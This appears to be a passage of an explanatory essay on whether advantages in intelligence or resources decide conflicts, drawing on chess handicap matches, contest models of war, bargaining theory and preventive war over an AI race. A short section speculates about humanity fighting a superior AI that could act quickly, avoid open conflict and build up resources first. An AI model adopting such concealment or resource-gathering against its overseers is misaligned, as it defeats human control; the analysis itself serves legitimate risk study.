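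titotal's chance of winning rose from about 2% to 90% as the advantage in material rose from 15% to 30%. A rook starts in the corner and often does little until late in the game, by which time Stockfish had usually won back most of the difference. titotal exchanged pieces at every opportunity, which simplified the game and increased the relative advantage, since a 9-point lead is proportionally larger at 27 points against 18 than at 39 against 30.

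The experiment was a response to Robert Miles, who had compared humanity facing a superior AI to an amateur facing a chess grandmaster. titotal answered that an amateur with an extra queen can beat even Stockfish, and that a large enough advantage in resources will defeat any level of intelligence.

Stockfish, however, wasn't built for handicap games. Several commenters in the LessWrong discussion of the experiment, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, pointed out that it chooses its moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly. It therefore avoids risky moves that would probably trick an amateur, so its results are only a lower limit on what a skilled player could achieve with the same pieces.

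Several people working independently of the main Leela Chess Zero project have since adapted its open-source chess program, Leela, for handicap games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports a match in which Leela started without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Leela won 14 games, drew two and lost two. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that Leela won six games, drew seven and lost one against another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, with the same handicap.

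Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, lost a blitz match to the chess program Leela 14–2 despite starting each game with an extra knight, and another 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. At an even faster speed, he could only draw a match with an extra queen. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the handicap programs on home computers, reports these results in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

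Slower games help the human. Joel Benjamin, also a grandmaster, had an extra knight in an eight-game match against Leela with long time limits. He led 4–3 before the last game, according to an update quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025).

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 slow games in which Leela started without a rook. It won 18, drew eight and lost five against players with an average rating of 2,166. In blitz, it had done slightly better with the same handicap against grandmasters rated about 2,714, so the longer time limit was worth roughly 600 rating points to the humans. Even with more time, the humans won only when they played almost flawlessly, with accuracy scores of at least 97%.

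In a challenge that finished by March 2026, Leela played without its queen and its opponents played without a knight, so Leela started with 30 points of material against 36. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player with a winning score over 30 consecutive blitz games. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), international masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slowest speed allowed. Only Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2,700 at blitz, came out ahead, by 20 to 14.

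The next table compares handicaps with the rating gaps that cancel them. The figures for human players are Kaufman's estimates, as quoted by titotal. Those for Leela come from the article on the Jerusalem tournament and apply to slow games. They are based on the assumption that Leela without a handicap is about as strong as Stockfish. The last column treats material as strength in the yardstick formula and gives the exponent at which the extra material offsets the gap in skill.

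| Stronger player | Missing pieces | Rating of an evenly matched opponent | Rating gap | Implied exponent for material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rated 1,100 | Knight | 900 | 200 | 14 |
| Human rated 1,800 | Knight | 1,400 | 400 | 29 |
| Human rated 2,400 | Knight | 1,800 | 600 | 43 |
| Leela | Knight | 2,600 | about 950 | about 70 |
| Leela | Rook | 2,400 | about 1,150 | about 50 |
| Stockfish | Two bishops | 1,100 | about 2,450 | about 85 |

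The exponents are rough, because the usual piece values describe the end of a game better than the beginning, and the Stockfish row is based on four games. But they are far higher than the exponents for compute. An advantage in resources is worth most to skilled players. A small lead in material is nearly decisive between equally skilled masters but matters much less to beginners, who soon lose pieces by accident. Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth perhaps 50 rating points to an average eight-year-old.

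It is doubtful how far any of this applies to a conflict with an AI. Both chess players see the whole board, take turns and follow fixed rules. titotal acknowledged that secret information, new technology, betrayal and a much wider choice of strategies would favour the more intelligent side. A fast AI could also act many times before its opponent responded, and it might avoid open conflict until it had built up resources.

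Some commenters argued that intelligence is more valuable in more complex settings. Nobody can reliably beat a competent player at noughts and crosses, but chess leaves more room for skill, and the real world leaves far more. One commenter concluded that even a small advantage in intelligence would probably be decisive. The Hex results support only part of this argument. Bigger boards allowed larger gaps in skill, but they didn't make a given ratio of compute more valuable.

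Another commenter replied that the real world is also much less predictable than chess, so greater intelligence might give an advantage only on average over a long time. In poker, hidden information should help a clever player, but luck also matters, and a player one standard deviation better than the opponent wins only 53% of matches. An AI discovered early could also face a far larger disadvantage in resources than a missing queen, such as having all the world's armed forces against it.

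### Ratings of AI models

Public leaderboards use the same mathematics to rank AI models. On Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' responses to the same prompt and vote for the one they prefer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. A lead of 10 points means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 51% of the time, counting ties as half. A lead of 30 points means 54%, and a lead of 100 means 64%.

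A vote records which answer someone preferred but not by how much. If everyone slightly preferred one model's tone, that model would win every comparison, and its rating would rise far above its rival's even though their answers were almost equally useful. If two models both answer easy questions correctly, voters may split evenly, even if only one model could design a working weapon or break into a computer network.

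The models in such a vote also don't act against each other. Neither can block the other's answer, steal its work or exploit its mistakes, and losing doesn't make a model worse at answering the next prompt. *ArtifactArena* (2026) comes closer to a contest because things built by AI models compete in games. It uses the same scale, but a model's rating in the tournament's games could be very different from its rating in a negotiation or a cyberattack.

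## How each side's effort responds to the gap

A country can choose how much of its wealth to spend on fighting a rival, whereas a chess player can't bring extra pieces to a game. The weaker side often has good reason to spend a larger share of its resources than the stronger side does. Hirshleifer (1991) observed in *The Paradox of Power* that, for this reason, poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position relative to richer ones. In the simplest model of this paradox, a country with twice its rival's resources ends up no richer than the rival.

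### Guns or butter

Two countries have resources R1 and R2, a mixture of land and labour. They put F1 and F2 into fighting and use the rest to produce goods. In the version that Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe, the goods of both countries go into a common pool, and the fight divides it. Side 1's average income is

p × T, where T = R1 + R2 − F1 − F2

Here T is total output, and p is side 1's share of it (or chance of taking it all) under the ratio form.

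When the decisiveness exponent m is 1, moving one unit from production to fighting raises side 1's share by p(1 − p)/F1. That is worth p(1 − p)T/F1 in income. The move also shrinks the pool by one unit, which costs side 1 its share of that unit, p. Side 1 does best where the gain equals the cost:

F1 = (1 − p)T

By the same reasoning, side 2 chooses F2 = pT. If side 1 made the larger effort, its share p would be above one half, but then the two equations would give side 1 the smaller effort. The equations are consistent only if both sides make the same effort and each takes half the output. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

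When one side has resources of 200 and the other has 100, each spends 75 on fighting. The richer side has 125 left for production and the poorer has 25, so they produce 150 between them and each ends with 75. The richer side spends 37.5% of its resources on fighting and the poorer side spends 75%.

The richer side could easily outspend its rival on fighting, but it would gain nothing by doing so. With one more unit of fighting, it would gain about half a unit of income and lose half a unit from lower production. Its extra resources go into a pool that both sides share, so the rival benefits from them as much as it does.

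The poorer country gains only relative to the richer one. If property were secure, the richer country would produce 200 and the poorer 100, and each would keep all of it, so the conflict leaves the richer country 125 worse off and the poorer 25 worse off.

### When the poorer side runs out

For other exponents, each side's fighting effort is m/(m + 1) of the two sides' average resources. The poorer side must be able to afford that:

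R2 ≥ m/(m + 1) × (R1 + R2)/2

Multiplying out gives (m + 2)R2 ≥ mR1, so incomes are equal only as long as

R1/R2 ≤ (2 + m)/m

Beyond that ratio, the poorer side puts all its resources into fighting and still can't match the richer side's effort. The ratio is 3 to 1 at an exponent of 1, and it falls quickly as contests become more decisive.

| Exponent m | Largest resource ratio with equal incomes | Incomes from resources of 200 and 100 |
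|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 100 and 100 |
| 1 | 3 | 75 and 75 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 and 50 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 54 and 29 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 69 and 12 |

According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, Hirshleifer called equal incomes the strong form of the paradox. In the weak form, the richer side stays ahead, but by less than it started with. At an exponent of 4, a 2:1 lead in resources becomes an income lead of about 1.85:1, so the weak form still just holds. The richer side extends its relative lead only when the exponent is above about 4.3. This fits Hirshleifer's conclusion that the rich gain relatively only if conflict is decisive enough.

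At low exponents, even a very large lead in resources becomes a smaller lead in income. If the resources are 1,000 and 100 and the exponent is 1, the incomes are about 537 and 232, so the poorer side ends up with more than twice what it could have produced in peace. With an exponent of 0.9, like the one fitted to twentieth-century battles, the two sides would have equal incomes as long as the richer had no more than 3.2 times the resources of the poorer. But an exponent for battles needn't apply to a whole war.

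These results depend on the two sides' goods simply adding up. Hirshleifer's model also allows them to be more valuable in combination, as when countries trade. In the notation of Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, a computer implementation of the model, total output is proportional to

(E1^(1/s) + E2^(1/s))^s

where E1 and E2 are the resources that the sides put into production, and s measures how much each side's production needs the other's. The additive case is s = 1. With s at 2, an exponent of 1 and resources of 200 and 100, the richer side takes about 57% of the income instead of half. The poorer side's goods are scarcer, so each unit adds more to the total, and the poorer side gives up more when it fights.

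### Better weapons and better factories

A lead in quality works differently from a lead in resources. Let each unit of side 1's fighting effort count as λ units, so that with an exponent of 1 its odds of winning are λF1/F2. The two rules for choosing effort don't change. Side 1 still spends (1 − p)T and side 2 spends pT, so F1/F2 equals (1 − p)/p, which is 1 divided by side 1's odds. Therefore

odds = λ / odds

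odds² = λ

odds = √λ

A side whose fighting effort is four times as effective gets odds of 2 to 1, or a 67% chance of winning. If each side has resources of 100, the more effective side spends 33 on fighting and its rival spends 67. If both spent the same amount, the more effective side would win 80% of the time, but it prefers to produce more goods and accept a smaller chance of taking the whole pool.

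The same thing happens in much more decisive contests. For any exponent m, the equilibrium odds are λ raised to the power m/(m + 1), as long as neither side runs out of resources. At an exponent of 10, a 10% edge in quality gives the leader a 72% chance of winning if efforts are equal, but only 52% if each side chooses its own effort. With 100 units each, the leader spends 87 on fighting and the follower 95, leaving 18 units of output to divide. The high exponent leads both sides to spend most of their resources without making the leader much more likely to win. If the leader's edge is 50%, the follower does run out of resources, and the leader wins about 72% of the time, compared with 98% at equal effort.

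Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that the side that is better at producing goods fights less and takes the smaller share, because it loses more output for each soldier it fields. If the exponent is 1 and both sides have equal resources, a side four times as productive as its rival takes only 33% of the total.

A lead in AI could be any of these. Better guidance software for missiles raises the quality of fighting. Automated factories raise productivity, so a country gives up more civilian output when it moves people and machines into fighting. More chips and money are extra resources that can go to either fighting or production. At an exponent of 1, doubling only the quality of fighting gives a country a 59% share, and doubling only productivity gives it 41%. A general-purpose AI that doubles both has the same effect as doubling the country's resources. If one of two countries that started with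 100 each had such an AI, both would end up with 75, as in the first example.

This is partly because the two sides are fighting over their own output. If they fight over something of fixed value instead, such as a third country's oil, the leader's effort doesn't shrink the prize. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* work out this case for an exponent of 1. The two sides make equal efforts whatever their quality, so a fourfold edge in quality gives the full 4-to-1 odds. If the prize is worth 100, each side spends 16 and the better one wins 80% of the time.

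Poverty matters here only when it stops a side from spending as much as it wants. With equal quality and a prize of 100, each side wants to spend 25 units. If one country has only 4 units, it spends all 4, its rich rival spends 16, and the poor country wins 20% of the time.

### Laboratory tests

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people. Participants played in pairs, each dividing a stock of resources between producing income for the pair and fighting over how to split it. Some kept the same partner throughout, and others changed partners each round.

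The theory predicts more fighting when the contest is more decisive, and predicts that the paradox will appear at low decisiveness but can disappear at high decisiveness. Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, report that participants produced less when the rules made fighting more effective. Under some rules, the pair's incomes were also closer together than their starting resources. The experiments therefore support the paradox, but only under certain conditions.

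Participants' choices were far closer to the equilibrium than to full cooperation, though they fought somewhat less than the theory predicts. They cooperated more when they kept the same partner, and more by the sixteenth round than on average over the experiment, which suggests some pairs learned to trust each other. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found a stronger effect in a related experiment. When people faced each other repeatedly, some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after fighting heavily at the start.

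People can also spend too much on preparing for a fight. Most participants in the experiment in *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus* (Clarke and Sopher, 2017) did so, although many then compromised even when fighting would have paid better.

All these participants knew the rules and could move resources freely between production and fighting. The results therefore show that people respond to the incentives in the model, but they can't show that countries face the same incentives.

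### When the larger effort always wins

When each side chooses its own effort, the outcome of a contest can stay uncertain even if luck plays no part in the fighting. In an all-pay auction, which is the limit of both standard contest success functions as luck is removed, the higher bid always wins and neither side gets its bid back.

If the prize is worth 100 to one side and 50 to the other, and both bid at the same time, each side has to bid unpredictably. If the first side always bid 30, the second would bid 31, and the first would then want to bid 32. Once the bidding reached 50, the second side would give up, and the first would want to cut its bid again. In equilibrium, the first side picks a random bid between 0 and 50. The second side bids nothing half the time and otherwise also picks a random bid between 0 and 50.

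The second side therefore wins half of the contests it enters, or 25% of all contests. In general, the lower-valuing side wins with probability V2/(2V1), where V1 and V2 are the higher and lower values. Its average payoff is zero, while its rival's is V1 − V2, or 50 in this example.

Ewerhart shows that an advantage in quality has the same effect as placing a higher value on the prize. If two sides value the prize equally but one is 10% more effective, the contest is equivalent to one between equally effective sides that value the prize at 110 and 100. The more effective side wins about 55% of the time.

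The table compares the stronger side's chance of winning in three contests where both sides choose their effort and can afford it.

| Quality edge | Sides fight over their own output, m = 1 | Fixed prize, m = 1 | Fixed prize, larger effort always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 to 1 | 51% | 52% | 55% |
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 75% |
| 4 to 1 | 67% | 80% | 88% |

Under Lanchester's square law, the same 10% edge would make victory certain, because the law takes both armies as given. In the auction, each side has to guess how much the other will commit.

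This uncertainty depends on secrecy. If the side that values the prize at 100 could openly commit 50 first, its rival would stay out and the leader would win every time. Its average profit would still be 50. So if satellites or spies reveal each side's preparations, a small lead could be worth much more than the last column of the table suggests.

A third contestant may drop out. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) proves that in the difference form, with any number of contestants, anyone who values the prize less than the top two do makes no effort once luck is small enough. If three contestants value the prize at 110, 100 and 90, the third then makes no effort, although its value is only 10% below the second's.

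### Peace, submission, insurgency and war

Under the ratio form, two sides with something to fight over never both stay unarmed, because a single soldier would win the whole prize against an unarmed opponent. Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989 that peace is possible under the difference form. When neither side has armed, one unit of effort raises a side's chance of winning by only k/4, where k measures how much each unit matters. If k is 0.04, that is one percentage point. With a prize worth 100 and effort costing 1 per unit, the first unit gains a side no more than it costs, so neither side arms and each keeps half the prize.

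If one side values the prize at 400 and the other values it at 100, the second side submits because any effort it made would exceed the value of the extra share it won. It spends nothing and keeps 7% of the prize, while the first side spends about 66 and takes 93%. By Ewerhart's equivalence, the split would be the same if both sides valued the prize at 100 and the first had a fourfold advantage in quality.

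A small edge can have a large effect here or none. Peace lasts as long as neither side values the prize at more than 4/k, which is 100 in this example. If both value it at 90 and one becomes 10% more effective, that is like its valuing the prize at 99, so neither side arms and the split stays 50–50. If both start at 100, the same improvement takes one side over the threshold. That side arms, the other submits, and the split becomes about 65–35.

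Hirshleifer left open what happens when both sides are above the threshold. Ewerhart found two more kinds of equilibrium. In an insurgency equilibrium, the stronger side makes a constant effort, while the weaker side usually does nothing but occasionally launches an attack larger than the stronger side's effort. In a war equilibrium, both sides vary their efforts unpredictably.

Ewerhart's equations predict an insurgency if k is 0.04, the stronger side values the prize at 2,500 and the weaker side values it at 200. The stronger side always spends about 125. The weaker side spends nothing 97% of the time and about 169 the other 3%, when it wins about 85% of the time. If the stronger side's valuation rises to 3,000, the weaker side attacks half as often but spends as much each time. The attacks stop only when the stronger side values the prize at about 3,800 or more, 19 times the weaker side's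 valuation.

Ewerhart proves that two sides that each make the best reply to the other's past behaviour will, over time, approach the pattern that random choices would produce, so neither has to randomise deliberately or work out the equilibrium.

In the model, new weapons could also change the type of conflict. If fighting becomes cheaper for a side that has submitted, it may start an insurgency and eventually a war. Ewerhart suggests the fur trade as a possible example, since it made firearms affordable for Native Americans in the seventeenth century. A large enough lead can end a war by forcing submission, as people often say the atomic bomb did in 1945. Ewerhart concludes that advances in weapons more often lead to conflict than end it.

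He chose these cases to illustrate the model, so they don't test it. The insurgency result also depends on how luck is distributed in the model. If luck is equally likely to take any value within a fixed range, instead of following a bell-shaped curve, insurgency occurs only when the weaker side values the prize at one exact amount.

### When the weaker side can't close the gap

The weaker side can offset a lead with extra effort only if it has the time, the resources and a strong enough reason to fight. A poor country needs time to move workers from farms into an army. In the example with resources of 200 and 100, if an attack comes while both sides are still spending half their resources on fighting, their efforts are 100 and 50. At an exponent of 1, the richer side then takes 67% of the output and keeps its full 2:1 advantage in income. A fast-growing AI lead might leave a rival too little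 time to respond, even if the rival had the resources.

The two sides may also care about the result to different degrees. For a fixed prize and an exponent of 1, each side's effort is proportional to how much it values winning, so

odds = λ × V1/V2

If one side is four times as effective as its opponent but values the prize a quarter as much, the two have an even chance of winning. This resembles the usual explanation of France's defeat in Indochina, which is that the Viet Minh cared more about the outcome.

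In Hirshleifer's model, the richer side holds back because it would rather produce goods than fight for a larger share. A government that wants victory above all else wouldn't. If both sides put all their resources into fighting, a side with 200 has a 67% chance of beating a side with 100 at an exponent of 1, and a 94% chance at an exponent of 4.

The basic model also puts all output at risk, although a defeated country may lose only a province. If half of each side's output is safe and the exponent is 1, the two sides still make equal efforts, but of only 37.5 each. Their incomes are then about 138 and 88, so the richer side keeps more than half of its relative lead.

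The paradox may also apply better within countries than between them. People with poor prospects at work give up little by turning to violence inside their own country. A more productive country can tax its citizens to pay for an army, so nobody gets protection without contributing. If production has diminishing returns, a rich country also loses relatively little by moving another worker into the army. Unproductive people could then do well within a group even though the more productive group usually defeats its neighbours.

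In Duffy and Kim's experiment, people in groups of ten each chose, over 30 rounds, whether to produce goods or steal them, and the producers decided how much of their time to spend on defence. Without a government, producers often defended themselves too little, which encouraged too many others to steal. In other groups, an eleventh participant acted as the government and set the level of defence for all producers, and theft almost disappeared.

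With the payoffs in that experiment, the theory predicts nearly four times as much output under a government, even though producers spend about 80% of their time on defence. A country that can control its internal conflicts this way has more to spend against foreign rivals. The two-sided model leaves out this advantage because it treats each country as a single decision-maker.

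## Bargaining and concession when the gap is known

Two countries that agree on who would probably win a war, and on how many lives and how much money would be lost, have a good reason not to fight. They could settle in advance on roughly the division the war would produce and avoid those losses. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that this makes war hard to explain even between governments that care only about their own interests.

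### The bargaining range

Suppose two sides dispute a territory worth 1. Both agree that side A would win a war with probability 0.8 and that a war would cost each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to A on average, and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to B. A should accept any share above 0.7. B should accept any deal that leaves it more than 0.1, which means a share for A of up to 0.9. Both sides therefore prefer every division between 0.7 and 0.9 to war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range:

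p − cA < A's share < p + cB

Here p is A's chance of winning, and cA and cB are the costs of war to A and B as fractions of the prize. The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. Where the deal falls within the range depends on who sets the terms. If A can make a final demand, it will ask for just under 0.9 of the prize. If B can make a final offer, A will get just over 0.7.

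The range rises and falls with p, so the decisiveness exponent determines how much a known gap helps the stronger side in negotiations. In the table, A is 10% stronger and the cost of war is 0.1 for each side throughout.

| Exponent m | A's chance of winning | Shares for A that both sides prefer to war |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 42% to 62% |
| 2 | 55% | 45% to 65% |
| 10 | 72% | 62% to 82% |
| 50 | 99% | 89% to 100% |

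If each side starts with half the territory, B has no need to concede anything when the exponent is 1 or 2. Half is already within the range, and A would lose by fighting for more. With a 10% edge, A's threat to fight becomes credible only when the exponent is above about 4.3. At an exponent of 10, B has to give up at least 12 percentage points, and at 50 at least 39. A small lead can therefore win large concessions without a battle, but only if a battle would be very decisive. (In the difference-form model of the previous section, a weaker side could also submit without negotiating.)

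Fearon's result requires three things. Both sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Their leaders must not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average value. And the sides must be able to divide the prize, or compensate whoever doesn't get it.

### Disagreement and bluffing

If both sides are optimistic, the range can disappear. In the example, A insists on at least 0.7. If B believes its chance of winning is 0.45 instead of 0.2, it insists on at least 0.35, and no division satisfies both.

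Fearon argues that two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting disagreement must come from something only one of them knows. They could end the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each wants a good deal and so has a reason to exaggerate its strength or hide its plans.

Before the war of 1904–05, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. It had repeatedly offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria, but the Russians saw no need to accept them. Japan couldn't easily correct their mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to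 work.

A war can also start when the sides agree on the odds, because one doesn't know the other's cost of fighting. Suppose A would win with probability 0.8 at a cost of 0.1, but as far as A knows, B's cost is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18. B will accept a demand for 0.82 in either case. If A demands 0.98, B gives in when its cost is high and fights when its cost is low, so A gets 0.98 half the time and a war worth 0.7 the other half. That averages 0.84, slightly more than 0.82, so A's best choice carries a 50% risk of war.

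B could announce that its cost of fighting is low, but A would learn nothing from this, because B would say the same if its cost were high. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia wouldn't tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be convincing, a government has to do something it wouldn't do if it were bluffing, such as mobilising its army, and doing so can make war more likely.

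Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, doubts that hidden information explains long wars. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters must have known a good deal about each other. Hidden information doesn't explain Britain's path to war in 1939 very well either. The British became less willing to concede as they learned more about Hitler's aims, whereas the standard model implies that better information should have led to a deal.

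### Promises that neither side can enforce

Some prizes seem impossible to divide. The immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, for example, was about which prince would become king of Spain. If A takes all of such a prize, B gets nothing, which is worse than the 0.1 it expects from fighting. Fearon thought few disputes are truly like this, because governments can compensate the loser with money or concessions on another issue. They could also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done to share out construction contracts.

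Powell argues that indivisible prizes aren't a separate cause of war. Both sides prefer a lottery that gives A the prize with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2 to a war with the same odds, because the lottery avoids the costs of fighting. But if B loses the lottery, it gets nothing, whereas fighting is still worth 0.1 to it, so it has a reason to ignore the result. Peace breaks down because B can't commit to accepting a loss in the lottery. A large advantage from firing first, as in some missile battles, causes the same kind of problem because it gives each side a reason to break an agreement by attacking.

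Peace can also fail because deterrence requires continued spending on arms. Suppose two equal sides are contesting a prize worth 1, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. Each side can expect 0.4 from fighting. In peace, each gets half the prize but must spend 0.15 every year to deter the other, which leaves 0.35. Both therefore prefer to fight if the winner will no longer need an army. Powell describes this mechanism as distinct from the others, and notes that it is missing from many models of war because they leave out the cost of arming.

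### When a rising rival provokes an attack

A side that is growing stronger may promise to be moderate in future, but nothing makes it keep that promise once it can demand more. In Fearon's account of preventive war, the declining side attacks early because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, even if it never expects its rival to attack.

Powell gives a condition for when this happens. Suppose a war destroys a fraction d of the prize for good, and the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase from p to p + Δ. If the declining side fights now, it can expect

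(1 − p)(1 − d)

If it waits, the rising side can insist on at least what a later war would be worth to it, (p + Δ)(1 − d). The most that the declining side can keep is then

1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)

If both sides are patient, so that what happens before the shift hardly matters, the declining side attacks when the first amount is larger than the second. That simplifies to

Δ(1 − d) > d

If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning causes war. Suppose the rising side's chance goes from 30% to 70%. The declining side gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the prize by fighting now and at most 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44 by waiting, so it attacks. If the rising side's chance goes up only to 50%, the declining side can keep 0.6 by waiting, so it doesn't attack.

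This calculation assumes that the declining side keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting later. In Fearon's version, the rising side sets the terms and takes those savings, so a much smaller shift in power is enough to make the declining side attack. If each period counts 10% less than the one before, and a war costs the declining side as much as the whole prize is worth in one period, it attacks when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise from 30% to 35%.

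A large, constant lead doesn't cause this kind of war. A country that would lose nine wars out of ten gets poor terms, but waiting doesn't make them worse. A smaller lead can be more dangerous if it is growing quickly, because the declining side has little time to benefit from its present strength. Suppose the rising side gives up the whole prize every year until its chance of winning has climbed from 30% to 70%, and takes 56% from then on. The table shows the declining side's average share if the climb is steady and each year again counts 10% less than the last.

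| Length of the climb | Average share from waiting | Average share from fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 56% |
| 2 years | 55% | 56% |
| 3 years | 59% | 56% |
| 4 years | 63% | 56% |

The declining side attacks if its rival's climb takes one or two years and waits if it takes three or four. Speed matters here only because the declining side values the near future more than later years. If it valued every future year equally, it would attack in all four cases.

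A high decisiveness exponent also makes growth in strength more dangerous. Suppose two patient sides start equal, one is about to become 50% stronger, and a war would destroy a fifth of the prize. The rising side's chance of winning goes from 50% to 60% if the exponent is 1 and to 69% if it is 2, and neither change is large enough to cause an attack. Above an exponent of about 2.7, the chance would rise by more than 25 percentage points, and the other side attacks before that happens. A high exponent therefore lets an established leader win concessions peacefully, but it also gives rivals more reason to stop a side from becoming the leader.

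The rising side can sometimes prevent its rival's attack by limiting its own growth or transferring some of its new strength to the rival. This is how Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation," in which a state that gained territory let others gain some too.

### Do weak states give in?

If strength brings concessions, we might expect threats from strong states to work more often. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded a change from another and threatened force if it refused. The target fully complied in 41% of them.

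| Threatening state's position | Threats | Target complied in full |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36% |
| Did not spend more | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target had none | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such nuclear advantage | 177 | 46% |

The relationship is the opposite of the simple prediction. Nuclear weapons contributed little even to the six successes by nuclear states against non-nuclear ones, since only the Soviet threat against France during the 1956 Suez crisis plausibly hinted at using them.

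These figures don't show that weakness helps a state get its way. A weak state probably makes threats only when it has some other advantage, just as outnumbered armies tend to attack only when they have one. When a gap is obvious, the weaker side may give way before anyone makes an explicit demand, and those cases never enter the data. The table also counts partial compliance as failure, although the bargaining model predicts compromise. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) similarly argues that most studies of nuclear threats don't take enough account of how states select the disputes in which they make threats.

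A stronger state can also ask for more. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, points out that larger demands carry a greater risk of war. In the earlier example, where A didn't know B's costs, A's best demand was 0.98 when its chance of winning a war was 80%. If that chance falls to 50%, its best demand falls to 0.68. B has a 50% chance of accepting in either case. So in this example, greater strength gets A a larger share but doesn't make its threats succeed more often. A test of whether weaker states concede would therefore have to measure how much they give up as well as how often they comply.

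That explains why success need not rise with strength, but not why it should fall. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, suggests reputation as the reason. A state that gives in once may encourage further demands, from the same rival or from others, so it loses more than the territory it hands over. Suppose B would get 0.1 from a war and expects to lose another 0.15 in future disputes if it concedes. It then needs 0.25 to accept a deal. A can offer that and keep 0.75, which is more than the 0.7 it would get from fighting. But if A doesn't know about the future loss and demands 0.85, B fights. If B's expected future loss is more than 0.2, no deal is better than war for both sides, even if A knows about the loss.

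Sechser argues that powerful states are especially likely to underestimate these costs, and illustrates this with the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Stalin demanded land near Leningrad and offered other land in exchange, but the Finns refused and fought. They lost about a tenth of their territory, more than Stalin had first asked for, but they kept their independence and inflicted far heavier losses than they suffered. Fearon cites the same case as an example of how a small state may fight a losing war to show that it is hard to subdue.

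Sechser's data support the claim that verbal threats alone seldom convince, though reputation may not explain the whole pattern. Threats succeeded 50% of the time when accompanied by a mobilisation or another show of force, and 12.5% of the time otherwise. Some of that difference could arise because states mobilise over the issues they care about most.

### Preventive war over AI

People who want their country to race for superintelligence often assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a well-informed rival would share this assumption and so would have reason to attack before the project was finished. They allow three exceptions: the rival may not understand what superintelligence would do, the leader may keep its project secret, or the rival may think it can still win the race.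 They think a project of the necessary scale is unlikely to stay secret. If the rival thinks it can still win, that implies the race is close, so the leader couldn't count on victory either.

Under Powell's condition, this argument depends on how far power would shift and how much a war would destroy. If two countries are equal now and superintelligence would make one of them certain to win, its chance of winning rises by 50 percentage points, and the other country attacks if a war would destroy less than a third of what is at stake. Because no shift can be larger than 100 points, the condition can never hold for a war that would destroy half or more, as a full nuclear exchange presumably would.

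Katzke and Futerman therefore consider limited attacks on data centres and chip factories, using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or possibly tactical nuclear weapons. If such an attack would destroy only 5% of the prize, a shift of little more than five points would justify it. However, the formula assumes one war settles the dispute permanently. Sabotage may only delay a project, and each repeat attack again risks escalation.

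Fearon doubts that AI would shift power between nuclear states by this much. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a disarming first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers almost simultaneously, and that nobody could test the operation beforehand. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or hide weapons in new places. Fearon concludes that the danger isn't likely enough to justify a pre-emptive attack. In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a government could start a preventive war over an advantage that its rival was never going to obtain.

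In work connected with RAND, Burdette and Demelash offer a framework for judging whether states might go to war to secure the benefits of AGI or deny them to a rival (*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race to artificial general intelligence") suggests that leaders who don't know how large or how close the danger is may feel strong pressure to act before it is too late, but may also hesitate to risk a war.

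Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose making the threat of sabotage official policy. Under their proposal, "mutually assured AI malfunction", any state that tried to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses this proposal. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience instead of threats of sabotage.

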